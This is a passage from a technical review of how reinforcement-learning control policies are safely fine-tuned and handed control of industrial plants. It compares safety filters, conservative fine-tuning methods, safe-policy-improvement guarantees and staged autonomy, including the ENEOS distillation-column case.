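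This guarantee holds only if the model is accurate and every safe state has at least one acceptable action. If the model underestimates the next temperature by 0.3°F, water at 44.9°F could reach 45.22°F. On a very hot day, the water might warm too fast even with every chiller at full power. Durkin and colleagues also say the guarantees are strong but often depend on accurate models, which many plants lack.

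Fixed rules, such as forbidding settings above 47°F or requiring two chillers in hot weather, need no model, and a program can enforce them exactly. The plant's building management system had such checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment. These rules guarantee only that certain commands are never sent, and their value depends on how well the engineer who writes them knows which commands are dangerous. Luo and colleagues could not measure how much each of their safeguards contributed, because the trial was too short and conditions varied too much.

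For their simulated polymer reactor, Durkin and colleagues developed a method that corrects actions instead of blocking them. They train a network to predict a cost ĉ(s, a), which is the distance of the polymer concentration and temperature from their targets. At each step, the program changes the policy's action a to

a − η ∇ₐ ĉ(s, a)

where ∇ₐ ĉ is the direction in which the predicted cost rises fastest and η sets the size of the correction. The network's design makes the predicted cost *convex* in the action, like a bowl without separate dips, so small enough corrections always lead towards the lowest predicted cost. But nothing guarantees that the real cost will fall too. In one scenario, the convex network's predictions were off by 2.20 on average, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network. It still controlled the reactor better, probably because its corrections were more consistent.

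The team tested the method on three changes in operating conditions, with 100 runs of each. On a scale where the worst recorded run scores 0 and the best 100, correction raised the average score of a behaviour-cloned policy from 39.5 to 71.3. The average for a policy trained with implicit Q-learning barely changed, from 92.0 to 92.3. During reactor startup, that policy's average score fell from 98.6 to 96.7, but its worst run improved from 72.7 to 81.1.

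These scores mainly measure how well the policy reaches its targets. The paper gives no violation counts, and the predicted cost has no term for a safety limit. In the hardest scenario, correcting the cloned policy made the temperature change more sharply at first, though it stayed within safe bounds in every run. Such changes would matter more in a reactor running closer to its limit, because an overheated reaction can run out of control. The team did not test a barrier function on the same reactor, so the results do not show which method would prevent more violations.

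### Violations when fine-tuning begins

Chen and colleagues give the clearest figures on early violations. They pretrained policies offline for simulated robots, then fine-tuned them with a cost budget of 20 per run. The table compares plain fine-tuning with their own method, Marvel. The first check came after 20% of the training. The policies in the last two rows were pretrained with a different offline method.

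| Task | Before fine-tuning | Plain, first check | Plain, end | Marvel, first check | Marvel, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 11.0 | 0.0 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 19.8 |
| BallRun | 3.0 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 14.0 | 71.1 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 19.5 |
| CarRun | 72.0 | 64.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| AntCircle | 39.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 17.0 | 180.5 | 15.4 | 19.2 | 20.0 |
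| BallCircle (other method) | 19.0 | 101.9 | 100.0 | 19.2 | 15.2 |
| CarRun (other method) | 17.0 | 38.1 | 50.1 | 60.0 | 19.2 |

Six of the eight policies started within the budget, but with plain fine-tuning, five of those six were over it at the first check. In all, six policies were over budget at that check. Four of them were still over it at the end, and two of those four had got worse.

The first BallCircle policy's cost fell to zero, but its return dropped from 166 to 55. Offline training had assigned high costs to unfamiliar actions, so the policy stayed close to the actions in its training data. Marvel first re-estimates the pretrained policy's rewards and costs from the offline data, using a variant of fitted Q evaluation. During fine-tuning, it then changes λ quickly when costs are high or rising. Marvel kept seven of the eight policies within the cost limit at the first check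 and all eight at the end.

On the ball and car tasks, the first check came after 100 policy updates with three runs each, which would be 300 days at a plant if each run took a day. The table therefore omits what happened in the first few runs, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Marvel's costs may jump at the start.

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) reports a small hardware test in which a robot arm had to reach targets while avoiding obstacles it had not met in training. In 20 tests on each of three tasks, the arm hit an obstacle 50–60% of the time before fine-tuning, 40–45% during it and 20–30% afterwards. Across the three tasks, collisions fell from 32 in 60 tests before fine-tuning to 14 in 60 afterwards. Violations were most common at the beginning here too, but in this case because the frozen policy was already colliding with unfamiliar obstacles, and further learning made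 these collisions less frequent.

The same paper shows why a well-run plant may have poor data for training a filter. In simulation, policies trained mostly on safe recordings became too aggressive and often broke limits, because the recordings contained too few violations for the learned model to predict their costs. Policies trained on too many unsafe recordings became overcautious.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, deliberately collected recordings of failures. Their filter predicts whether an action will soon lead to a failure that needs human help, such as a broken object. If the risk is too high, a separate recovery policy acts instead. The team trained the filter and recovery policy before fine-tuning and kept both frozen during it. Using them reduced failures by an average of 44% in simulation and by 73% over 50 training runs per task on a real robot arm, compared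 with fine-tuning without them.

The filtered policies still failed between 879 and 3,393 times in a million simulated steps, depending on the task. At 288 decisions a day, the higher rate would mean about one failure a day. The results give only totals, so they do not show whether failures were concentrated at the start. Collecting the examples also required people to guide the real robot into failures, which is easier when a failure risks a replaceable object than when it overheats a server room.

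SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to ruling out early violations. It starts with a cautious policy trained offline or in a simulator. Before each new action, it adds the safety cost so far in the run to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the cautious policy takes over after that action. It allows the action only if the total is below the budget. With a budget of 20 and a cost so far of 12, it allows an action with an estimated further cost of 5. If the estimate is 9, the cautious policy acts instead.

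The team proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training run, assuming that the cautious policy is safe to begin with and that the learned model's error range contains the truth. In practice, the error range comes from disagreement between neural networks, so SOOPER, like the cooling plant's filter, can fail when all the networks are wrong in the same way.

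The experiments recorded the highest cost at any point in training, which is more useful for judging the first weeks than a final score. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five simulated tasks with altered physics. It also stayed within budget on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around tyres, and roughly doubled the starting policy's reward there. But the simulated costs were averages over 128 runs, so single runs could still have exceeded the budget.

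The guarantee also depends on dividing operation into separate runs. SOOPER discounts costs from the start of each run, so with γ = 0.99 a violation after 288 steps, or one day at the cooling plant, counts about 6% as much as one at the start. The check would steadily weaken at a plant that runs continuously. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an unsolved problem.

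## Conservative fine-tuning

When fine-tuning starts, a policy can change faster than its value estimates become reliable, and its performance drops. Conservative fine-tuning slows the change. Engineers can penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, keep the recorded data in training, collect live data with the policy frozen before updating it, or hand over control of each run gradually. These methods vary widely in how much of the drop they prevent. Most also slow learning, and some stop it, which leaves the plant running a mediocre policy for longer.

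### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

The most direct method changes what the policy tries to maximise. In each state s, it now maximises

E[Q(s, a)] − β D(π, π₀)

where E averages over the actions a that the current policy π would choose, π₀ is a frozen copy of the pretrained policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) over those same actions. It is zero when the two policies choose every action equally often, and large when the new policy favours actions that the old one almost never took.

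If the policy could take any form, the best choice in a state would be

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) / β)

Suppose the pretrained policy picks action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The value function rates A at 10 and B at 12, but B is really worth 5. If the penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy has weight β = 4, the fine-tuned policy picks B 15% of the time. With β = 1 it picks B 45% of the time, and with β = 0.25 it almost always does. A strong penalty limits the damage from a wrong estimate until live rewards correct it. If B really were worth 12, the same penalty would delay an improvement.

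A behaviour-cloning penalty works similarly but pulls the policy towards the recorded actions. In a plant, those actions came from the old controller, so the penalty pulls the policy back towards that controller even where pretraining had improved on it.

Cho and colleagues argue that the penalty should be temporary. Their method, ANCHOR, lowers it in a straight line:

β_t = β₀ max(1 − t/T, 0)

Here t counts the steps of fine-tuning, and T, the length of the fade, was between 40,000 and 160,000 steps. The researchers compared ANCHOR with six other methods on six simulated tasks, with five runs per task and no recorded data during fine-tuning. The other methods included WSRL, the warm-up method of Zhou and colleagues, and PORL, which keeps the pretrained policy but trains a new value function. The drop in the table is the fall from the starting success rate to the lowest point in the first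 100,000 steps. The table omits SAC, which was also compared but had no offline training and so no pretrained performance to lose.

| Method | Success before fine-tuning | Early drop (points) | Success after 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 45.7% | 11.7 | 95.7% |
| WSRL | 45.0% | 36.7 | 84.2% |
| PORL | 48.8% | 47.3 | 79.2% |
| Calibrated Q-learning | 44.3% | 34.5 | 69.2% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 41.3% | 38.5 | 61.7% |
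| Implicit Q-learning | 27.8% | 23.7 | 18.5% |

At its worst, ANCHOR lost about a quarter of its starting success, while every other method in the table lost more than three-quarters. The small absolute drop for implicit Q-learning is misleading because that policy had little success to begin with.

The comparison probably overstates ANCHOR's advantage. The team picked the best of 18 combinations of settings for each task, while the rival methods mostly used published settings. A plant owner can't fine-tune 18 times and keep the best result. Still, ANCHOR also reduced the drop when the team moderately changed the penalty's strength and duration on the three tasks where they tested this, so the benefit does not depend on one exact setting.

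ANCHOR also needs a good starting policy. On the door-opening task, where the pretrained policy succeeded only 26% of the time, every method's success rate fell to zero at some point. In a larger maze, ANCHOR finished below its starting level.

Tests with cloning penalties show why the fade matters. On *kitchen-partial*, the simulated kitchen task, a policy trained with a strong, permanent penalty finished at 57% success. Fading the same penalty to zero raised final success to 99% and reduced the early drop from 22 points to 11. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, success dropped by almost 70 points whether or not the penalty faded. On a task where a robot hand had to turn a pen, the permanent penalty limited the drop to 7 points, half of ANCHOR's, but final success was 93% instead of 100%.

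Another method, PROTO, penalises the policy's distance from a reference that slowly follows it. Each small change then receives only a small penalty, but many small changes can add up to a large one. Wang and colleagues tested PROTO and two other methods meant to be stable, starting each from a nearly optimal policy. With each method, performance dropped on at least one of two walking tasks. In Cho and colleagues' version of the pen task, performance dropped by 46 points with PROTO and 14 with ANCHOR, although other settings also differed. In one maze, PROTO did slightly better than ANCHOR.

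In a plant that makes 288 decisions a day, ANCHOR's penalty would take 139 to 556 days to fade. It would cover the first weeks, but it would still restrain the policy somewhat long after the operator expected results.

### Keeping the old data, or fading it out

Engineers can also draw part of each training batch from the recorded data, a technique called *replay*. Zhou and colleagues found that replay prevented a collapse, but de Lara and Shkurti found that it often did not. In a control experiment on four tasks, Cho and colleagues varied the data and the pessimistic penalty on Q-values separately, which helps explain the disagreement.

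| Fine-tuning with conservative Q-learning | Early drop (points) | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Live data only, penalty removed | 51 | 67% |
| Recorded and live data, penalty removed | 50 | 85% |
| Recorded and live data, penalty kept | 40 | 75% |

On average across tasks, replay alone raised final success by 18 points and barely changed the early drop. Also keeping the pessimistic penalty made the drop 10 points smaller but lowered final success by 10 points. This fits the earlier results, since only Zhou and colleagues kept the offline method's pessimism. Results varied widely between tasks, though. With replay, keeping the penalty reduced the drop from 65 points to 28 on the pen task but increased it from 15 to 28 on the door task.

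Replay with a pessimistic method can also be slow. Zhou and colleagues compared calibrated Q-learning, fine-tuned with its recorded data, against RLPD, a method that starts with untrained networks and takes half of each batch from the recorded data. RLPD learned faster on all three tasks shown, which suggests that pessimism can remove most of the head start that pretraining provides. The result doesn't justify starting from scratch in a plant, because an untrained policy would begin by choosing settings almost at random.

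A compromise is to start with the offline objective and move gradually to the online one. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, train on the mixture

J = (1 − α) J_offline + α J_online

and raise α from 0 to 1 in a straight line. The first term uses recorded data and the offline method's restraints, and the second uses live data. A quarter of the way through the fade, the offline term still has three times the weight of the online one.

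The tests covered 14 simulated tasks, with five runs each. After 500,000 live steps, smoothing scored 77.6 overall, compared with 58.2 for switching abruptly from the offline to the online objective and 65.9 for the best competing method. Most of the gain came from a few tasks. Smoothing averaged 83.3 in mazes, against 46.4 for the abrupt switch, but only 73.7 against 70.2 on walking and running tasks. On robot-hand tasks, smoothing averaged 75.9 and the abrupt switch 58.1. Most of that difference came from one door-opening task, where smoothing scored 63.4 and the abrupt switch scored 0.3.

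These are final scores, so they don't show how far performance fell at the beginning. The closest evidence comes from image classification. When a network moved on to new classes of images, its accuracy on the old ones temporarily fell sharply, and smoothing made this fall much smaller. An image classifier has an easier problem than a controller, because its mistakes don't affect which images it sees next.

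Patil and colleagues also found that fading too slowly can hurt performance. In image tests with a changing task, stretching the fade over all of training made the results clearly worse because the network spent too long learning from outdated data. Their control tasks used fades of 50,000 steps, or 250,000 for the mazes. These would take a plant 174 and 868 days respectively, and by then its recorded data might describe equipment that has since worn or been replaced.

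### Letting the frozen policy go first

WSRL, the method of Zhou and colleagues, needs no recorded data after pretraining. It first runs the frozen policy for 5,000 steps and stores the resulting data. Ordinary online training then starts from the pretrained policy and value function, without pessimism, at four updates per live step. Zhou and colleagues think the warm-up helps because the frozen policy mostly visits states whose values are not badly underestimated, which makes the first training targets less likely to start the downward spiral described earlier.

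Filling the memory with data from random actions was little better than leaving it empty. Filling it with an equal number of steps from the old recordings also worked less well than a warm-up. A warm-up of 1,000 steps sometimes made training unstable, while one of 20,000 steps slowed later improvement on one kitchen task.

WSRL outperformed the offline methods on all seven tasks in the main comparison when no method could keep recorded data. When the other methods kept their data, WSRL still learned at least as fast, and it usually reached higher final performance than calibrated Q-learning. WSRL mastered block insertion on a real robot arm in 18 minutes, while a method that learned from scratch with the same recordings had no successes after 50 minutes.

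However, the warm-up did not remove the drop. Zhou and colleagues checked the policy every 2,000 steps and saw performance dip once learning began, though it recovered faster than with conservative or calibrated Q-learning. To test whether the value function needed more time, they froze the policy and trained only the value function for 10,000 or 30,000 steps. Performance still dipped when they began training the policy too. At a plant, those freezes would delay policy training by 35 and 104 days without preventing the drop.

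Some dip may be unavoidable, as Zhou and colleagues argue, but it can be much smaller than theirs. Cho and colleagues gave both WSRL and ANCHOR a 5,000-step warm-up. On the two kitchen tasks, WSRL's success fell by 68 and 42 points, and ANCHOR's by 6 and 3. ANCHOR also kept some pessimism on these tasks, but the KL penalty seems to explain much of the smaller drop, because the drop was large again without it.

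In *FORCE*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned large robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Before full fine-tuning, a warm-up stage adds live runs to the recorded data and retrains on both. The policy then keeps learning from recorded and successful runs. For other situations, it can propose several actions and imitate only those whose estimated value is at least the proposals' average.

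On a real robot arm, average success over six tasks rose from 48.3% before online fine-tuning to 98.3% after it, and average steps per task fell from 115 to 39. In simulation, removing the warm-up caused an immediate drop in performance and increased the number of live steps needed to reach 80% success. The increase was from 12,000 to 14,000 steps on the least affected task and from 4,000 to 8,000 on the most affected one.

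FORCE may get more from its warm-up than WSRL does because it continues to hold the policy close to good examples. Zhang and colleagues did not run the real arm without a warm-up, and they report its success only before and after fine-tuning. Their hardware results therefore show that fine-tuning worked, but not how the arm behaved during it.

A 17-day warm-up is still worthwhile for a plant, because it shows the operator how well the frozen policy really performs.

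### Handing over part of each run

*Jump Start* (Uchendu and colleagues, 2023) splits each run between two policies. A guide policy, trained offline, acts for the first h steps, and a learning policy acts for the rest. At first h is almost the whole run, so the learner controls only the end. The idea is to leave little time for the learner's mistakes to cause further trouble, since an early mistake can put the system in an unfamiliar state for the rest of the run.

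The program lowers h when recent returns are within a set tolerance of the best so far. Wang and colleagues found this tolerance hard to choose. The learner gains control too quickly and performance falls if the tolerance is too large, but it may never gain control if the tolerance is too small. Policies trained on expert data needed a smaller tolerance than those trained on mediocre data, so the operator would have to tune it on the live system.

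Their alternative, *Automatic Jump Start*, replaces the average of recent returns with fitted Q evaluation, the forecasting method described earlier. After each run, the program does the following:

1. It updates the learner with a standard online method and the guide with a cautious offline one.
2. It estimates the return of the combined policy, with the guide acting for h steps and the learner for the rest.
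3. If the estimate is at least as high as the one made before fine-tuning, it lowers h by 2T/j, where T is the length of a run and j is the planned number of runs.

Suppose a plant treats each day as a run of 288 decisions and plans 120 days of fine-tuning. Each successful check gives the learner control of another 4.8 decisions, or 24 minutes of the day. If every check succeeds, the learner has full control after 60 days. If a check fails, h does not change.

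Wang and colleagues tested Automatic Jump Start on three simulated robots with three datasets each, running every combination 15 times with default settings. Fine-tuning with the cautious method alone largely avoided the performance drop but learned slowly. The standard online method learned quickly, but its performance dropped sharply. Automatic Jump Start had only a slightly larger drop than the cautious method, and its final improvement was similar to the standard method's. Versions of the original Jump Start were a little steadier but improved less.

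The speed of the handover depended on the quality of the guide. When a simulated runner had a mediocre guide, the learner's share of the steps grew quickly. With a nearly optimal guide, it levelled off at under 100 of 1,000 steps, which seems sensible because there was little left to gain.

The team also tried handing over control on fixed timetables, using three curve shapes at four speeds each, and all twelve led to severe performance drops. This is probably the most useful result for an operator, since a timetable such as "two more hours each week" is the obvious way to hand over a plant. A timetable keeps giving the learner more control even when the learner is doing badly.

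The method could be less reliable in a plant for two reasons. First, the performance estimate may be inaccurate. Fitted Q evaluation ranked policies almost at random in the *NeoRL* walking tests, and an estimate that is too high would lead the program to give the learner control too early. This problem should be milder here, because the combined policy starts out nearly identical to the guide and the program keeps updating the estimate with live data. Second, a plant keeps running when the day ends. If the learner switches off a chiller at 11.50 pm, the guide has to deal with the effects after midnight. The operator would need to choose a quiet period for the learner, such as a mild night, instead of relying on the end of the run to limit the damage.

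### Guarantees relative to the incumbent

All these methods are designed to preserve the pretrained policy's performance. A plant owner cares more about whether the new policy performs as well as the old controller, and the pretrained policy may already be worse than that controller. Separate theoretical work seeks guarantees that a new policy will be no worse, or only slightly worse, than the old controller.

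Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), use a statistical test to decide whether to replace the incumbent policy. They divide the logs in two, use one part to find a promising policy, and use the other to calculate a lower limit on its return. They accept the new policy only if that limit is above a chosen standard, such as the incumbent's return. Testing on separate data avoids the inflated estimates that come from evaluating a policy on the data used to select it.

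The test relies on importance weighting, described earlier. It assumes that runs are independent, that returns have known limits, and that the logs include the probability of each action. It can also need an enormous amount of data. Suppose a day's return lies between 0 and 1, and the new policy appears to be 0.02 better than a known incumbent. A simple bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2 × 0.02²)

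days of data, where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.05, n is about 3,745 days, or over ten years, even if the new policy itself produced the data. If the reweighting can double a return, the requirement is four times as high. Thomas and colleagues use tighter bounds, along with approximate tests that need less data but may be wrong more often than δ. For a policy that makes 288 decisions a day, the weights can also become far larger than 2.

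*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), by Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, introduces SPIBB, a method that constrains individual actions in each state rather than judging the policy as a whole. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in the logs for each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the incumbent did. It can redistribute only the remaining probability among the other actions.

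Suppose the incumbent uses pump A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, and the logs contain enough examples of A and B but only three of C. The new policy keeps C at 10% and gives the other 90% to whichever of A and B looks better. With high probability, the new policy's return is no more than a small margin below the incumbent's. The margin is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many examples of each action.

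SPIBB requires the incumbent policy's action probabilities, either known or estimated, and its proof assumes a finite number of states. The cooling plant's policy used 50 measurements, many of them continuous, so two states are almost never identical. Engineers would have to group similar states, and the guarantee would then depend on how well they chose the groups.

Both methods have a more basic problem when the incumbent controller follows fixed rules. If it always chose pump B in a given state, the records contain no evidence about the other pumps in that state. SPIBB then gives those pumps the incumbent's probability of zero and returns the incumbent unchanged, while the statistical test has no recorded runs to reweight. An owner who wants a guarantee that a new action is safe would first have to let the incumbent vary its settings a little while recording.

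The theory of *conservative bandits* covers learning that continues after launch. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses one of several actions, and each choice affects only the reward in that round. Wu, Shariff and colleagues, in *Conservative Bandits* (2016), require that after every round t

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t

where μ₀ is the incumbent's average reward and α is the share the operator is willing to lose. The program picks a promising action, assumes a pessimistic reward for it, and checks whether the total would still satisfy the rule. If not, it uses the incumbent for that round.

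Suppose the incumbent earns 10 a day, a new policy could earn as little as 0, and α is 5%. After 19 days with the incumbent, the total is 190. If the new policy then earned nothing for a day, the total would still meet the 20-day requirement of 0.95 × 10 × 20 = 190, so the program can try the new policy for one day. With α = 1%, it has to wait 99 days. If earlier data showed that the new policy earns at least 8 a day, the wait with α = 5% would be only 3 days. Offline evidence is therefore useful even when it can't prove that the new policy is better, because it limits how much a trial day could lose.

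This guarantee covers the running total from the first day, so it is unusually relevant to the first weeks. But it assumes that each choice has no later effects and that average rewards stay the same. Treating a whole day as one round helps with the first assumption, but a change of season still violates the second. The rule also protects the average reward, not the safety limits, so large energy savings on one day could offset an overheated server room on another.

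### Caution suits short deployments

Whether caution helps depends on how long the policy will run. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvári (2025) analyse this in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, also for bandits. A pessimistic program picks the action with the highest lower limit on its estimated reward, while an optimistic one picks the action with the highest upper limit and so tries actions it knows little about.

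Whether it is worth trying a new setting can depend on how long the policy will be in use. In a hypothetical case, a familiar setting earns 10 a day, while an untried one has a 20% chance of earning 13 and an 80% chance of earning 8. It takes ten days to find out which. During the trial, the operator loses an average of 1 a day compared with the familiar setting, or 10 in total. Afterwards, the operator has a 20% chance of gaining 3 a day, which is worth 0.6 a day on average. The expected gains make up for the loss about 17 days after the trial ends. If the policy is used for only 20 days, including the trial, the expected net loss is 4. Over a year, the expected net gain is 203.

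A pessimistic algorithm does well early because it can match any policy that the logs cover well. An optimistic one explores too much at first but eventually approaches the best possible policy. Sentenac and colleagues therefore propose starting pessimistically and becoming more optimistic as the rounds go on. They prove that their algorithm, which doesn't need the number of rounds to be specified in advance, does nearly as well as the better of the two approaches at any time.

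The proof covers only bandits, but the fading penalties in ANCHOR and loss smoothing follow a similar pattern. A month of 8,640 decisions at a plant is a short horizon compared with those in simulated experiments, which favours starting very cautiously.

### When slower learning stops paying

In the running example, the new policy breaks a temperature limit on 1% of decisions for 30 days, against 0.1% for the incumbent, and causes about 78 extra violations. Suppose conservative fine-tuning holds the rate to 0.4% but doubles the learning period to 60 days. The excess rate is now 0.3 percentage points, and the total is

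288 × 60 × 0.003 ≈ 52 violations

That is a third fewer. If learning takes 90 days, the total returns to 78 and there is no reduction. If the policy never improves, the extra violations reach about 315 in a year. A penalty that prevents a bad month can therefore cause more violations than it prevents, unless someone notices that the policy isn't improving and restores the old controller.

Delay also costs money. If the finished policy saves $200 of electricity a day, waiting another 30 days for it costs $6,000, or about $230 for each of the 26 violations prevented. That is cheap if the violations endanger equipment, but expensive if each one exceeds the limit by a fraction of a degree for five minutes.

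The rate of 0.3 points is an assumption. The fine-tuning experiments in this section measured returns or success rates, and ANCHOR includes no tests under hard safety limits. The assumed reduction is at least plausible, since ANCHOR's early performance drop was about two-thirds smaller than WSRL's, but violations may not shrink in proportion to the performance drop. Staying close to the starting policy also preserves its faults. The robot arm that Cao and colleagues tested, for example, started out unsafe and hit fewer obstacles as it learned. For a policy like that, a strong penalty would prolong the dangerous period, and a filter that blocks unsafe actions would be a better first step.

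## Staged autonomy in plants and buildings

Unlike conservative fine-tuning, which limits how quickly a policy changes, staged autonomy limits how much of the plant the policy controls. Operators hand over control in steps and set a condition to meet before each one. Staging reduces the number of exposed decisions in the excess-harm formula, but it lowers the policy's violation rate only if people use the early steps to find and repair faults. Even then, some faults stay hidden until the policy has more control.

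### The steps and what each one hides

After tests in a simulator, a plant can run the policy in *shadow mode*, which logs the policy's commands without carrying them out. In *advisory mode*, the policy recommends settings and a person decides whether to use them. Automatic control usually begins within limits, such as a few machines, a narrow range of settings or certain hours.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it hides | Reasonable evidence for moving on |
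|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Unstable control, behaviour in rare conditions | Anything the simulator gets wrong | Correct responses to changes that engineers understand |
| Shadow mode | Faulty sensors, unfamiliar inputs, extreme commands | The effect of every command | An explanation for each large departure from the old controller, in varied weather |
| Advisory mode | The effects of accepted advice, operators' objections | The effects of rejected advice | Few rejections on safety grounds, as a share of all advice |
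| Limited automatic control | The effects of the policy's own decisions | Behaviour outside the limits, errors that other equipment corrects | A violation rate no higher than the old controller's in similar conditions |
| Full control | Results over whole seasons | What the old controller would have done on the same days | Occasional days back on the old controller, for comparison |

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for the chilled-water valves that cool a hotel. The team's first simulator predicted each reading from the seven most similar moments in the building's logs. In those logs, valves tend to be open when rooms are hot, because the old controller opens a valve when a room gets hot. For some units, the simulator reproduced that pattern instead of the cooling that an open valve causes. In a check of 45 units, simulated energy use moved in the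 opposite direction to the valve on 26 of them. The team added corrections but dropped the simulator for the next version of the policy.

The first version has run in shadow mode on 104 units since September 2026, which exposed problems that the simulator had not. On one type of unit that was absent from its training, the policy kept jumping between extreme valve positions. The fans on those units were off in 23% of readings, although the exported data had always shown them running. An energy meter also needed repair, so the team could not yet calculate savings.

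Shadow mode can't show what would have happened if the plant had followed the policy's commands. If the policy would open a valve to 60% and the old controller opens it to 40%, the next temperature reading reflects the 40%, and the policy bases its next command on that reading. Ali and colleagues therefore use the logs for a narrower check of how often the policy would move the valve in the physically sensible direction when it departs from the old controller by at least five percentage points. They conclude that offline and shadow tests can show that a policy is fit to take control, but only an active pilot can show that it performs better than the old controller.

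The software can promote a unit from shadow to active after as little as five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%. An operator can also promote it. In either case, a separate register must list the unit as live before any command reaches its valve. Five hours is 60 decisions, which could all fall on one mild night. Even under automatic control, a policy that breaks a limit on 1% of its decisions has a 55% chance of making 60 decisions without a violation.

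Proving an energy saving takes much longer. The team calculates that a pilot needs about four weeks to measure a 10% saving to within half its size at 68% confidence, and about four months for a 5% saving. Operators who wait for proof of savings before widening control will therefore have plenty of time to look for violations, but they could miss a bad first month if they look only at the energy bill.

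Limits on automatic control reduce the energy it saves, some more than others. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) calculated the possible savings for the Frontier supercomputer with a physics model and a conventional optimiser. Adjusting both the water flow and its temperature saved 30.1% of the energy. Limiting how fast the settings could change reduced this to 27.8%, while adjusting only the flow saved 20.4%. If a learned policy behaves similarly, a speed limit would sacrifice less of the savings than restricting the policy to the flow, and it would also give people time to react. The hotel's valves can move only ten percentage points every five minutes, so a wrong command would take 50 minutes to close a fully open valve.

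### Why advice looks safer than control

In advisory mode, operators reject suggestions that look dangerous, so the plant's record reflects both the policy and the operators' judgment. In the running example, the new policy breaks a temperature limit on 1% of its decisions and the old controller on 0.1%. Suppose the policy spends its first 30 days in advisory mode, and operators catch nine in ten of the suggestions that would break the limit.

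| 30 days, 8,640 decisions | Violations |
|---|---|
| Old controller | 9 |
| New policy, advisory mode | 9 |
| New policy, automatic control | 86 |

In the plant's records, the new policy appears exactly as safe as the old controller. The other 78 violations were only in rejected suggestions, so a plant that doesn't log those suggestions has no record of them.

The 86 may also be too low. When an operator rejects a bad setting and enters a better one, the water stays at its usual temperature, and the policy makes its next suggestion from a familiar state. Under automatic control, the water would warm up, and the policy would have to recover from a state that may be missing from its training data. This is how one mistake leads to others in a cloned policy, but in advisory mode a person corrects the first one. The policy could therefore give advice for six months without ever having to recover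 from its own errors.

Advice can also make a policy look worse than it is. Operators may reject a good setting because it is unfamiliar, or enter it late, and the plant then loses the saving. If they get tired and accept every recommendation, they no longer protect the plant, but the record reflects the policy's own performance more accurately.

Engineers can correct the evaluation by judging the policy on all its suggestions, including those operators rejected. For each rejection, they can record the reason and estimate what the setting would have done. The estimate has to come from a model or from experience, so it is least reliable for unusual settings, which operators are also most likely to reject.

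### ENEOS Materials: from advice to routine control

The best-known industrial case, at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, followed nearly all of these steps. The plant uses a distillation column to purify butadiene, an ingredient in the synthetic rubber the company makes. Operators used to adjust two valves manually about every 15 minutes to keep the column's liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed this, partly because rain or snow could change the outside temperature suddenly.

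Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* gives the fullest account of the steps. It reports on a talk by an ENEOS manager at a 2026 conference held by Yokogawa, which supplied the policy and sponsored the coverage. According to the report, the team trained the policy in a simulator, and engineers then reviewed its behaviour against plant data. If they could not explain an action or see a clear energy benefit, they sent the policy back for more training. For the next six months, the policy recommended settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system by hand.

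Automatic control began on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specification. The policy worked within fixed limits, and the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed on. The policy has since run in routine production for more than four years, without problems caused by the model, according to the manager.

The companies' statements from the time confirm the dates. Yokogawa's original announcement (2022) describes an 18-month project, partly funded by a Japanese government safety programme. Before giving the policy control, the team checked how it would have responded to past problems at the plant. With live data, they checked whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions. The announcement does not give the length of the advisory phase, so the six-month figure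 comes from the later account.

A year later, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the policy. Yokogawa had begun selling the technology as a service the month before. The policy had worked across a seasonal temperature range of about 40°C and used 40% less steam than operators had previously used to hold the liquid level manually. The company did not describe alternating between the policy and manual control to compare them in similar weather.

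According to an interview in Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators had already spent six months reviewing the policy's advice, but this had apparently not prepared them for everything it would do. They may have rejected such moves during those months, or the policy may have reached situations that had not come up while people were choosing the settings. Some operators had wanted to intervene, so the record of "no manual takeover" shows only that nobody did.

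The two later statements conflict on what happened next. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. According to the customer story, a new, more stable version replaced it in April 2022, after a shutdown. These may be different shutdowns. But if the customer story is right, the year of good results came partly from a different policy than the one that ran for 35 days, and nobody has described the new version's first weeks in operation.

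All of this evidence comes from companies with a product or a success to promote. Their written accounts don't include the number of alarms or level excursions in the policy's first weeks or under the operators before it, so an outsider cannot calculate an excess violation rate. But a policy that badly mishandled the column would probably not have stayed in routine production for four years. The case shows that a staged handover can work for a small, well-chosen task. How much the staging contributed is unknown, because nobody tried the same policy without it.

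### Alternating days with the old controller

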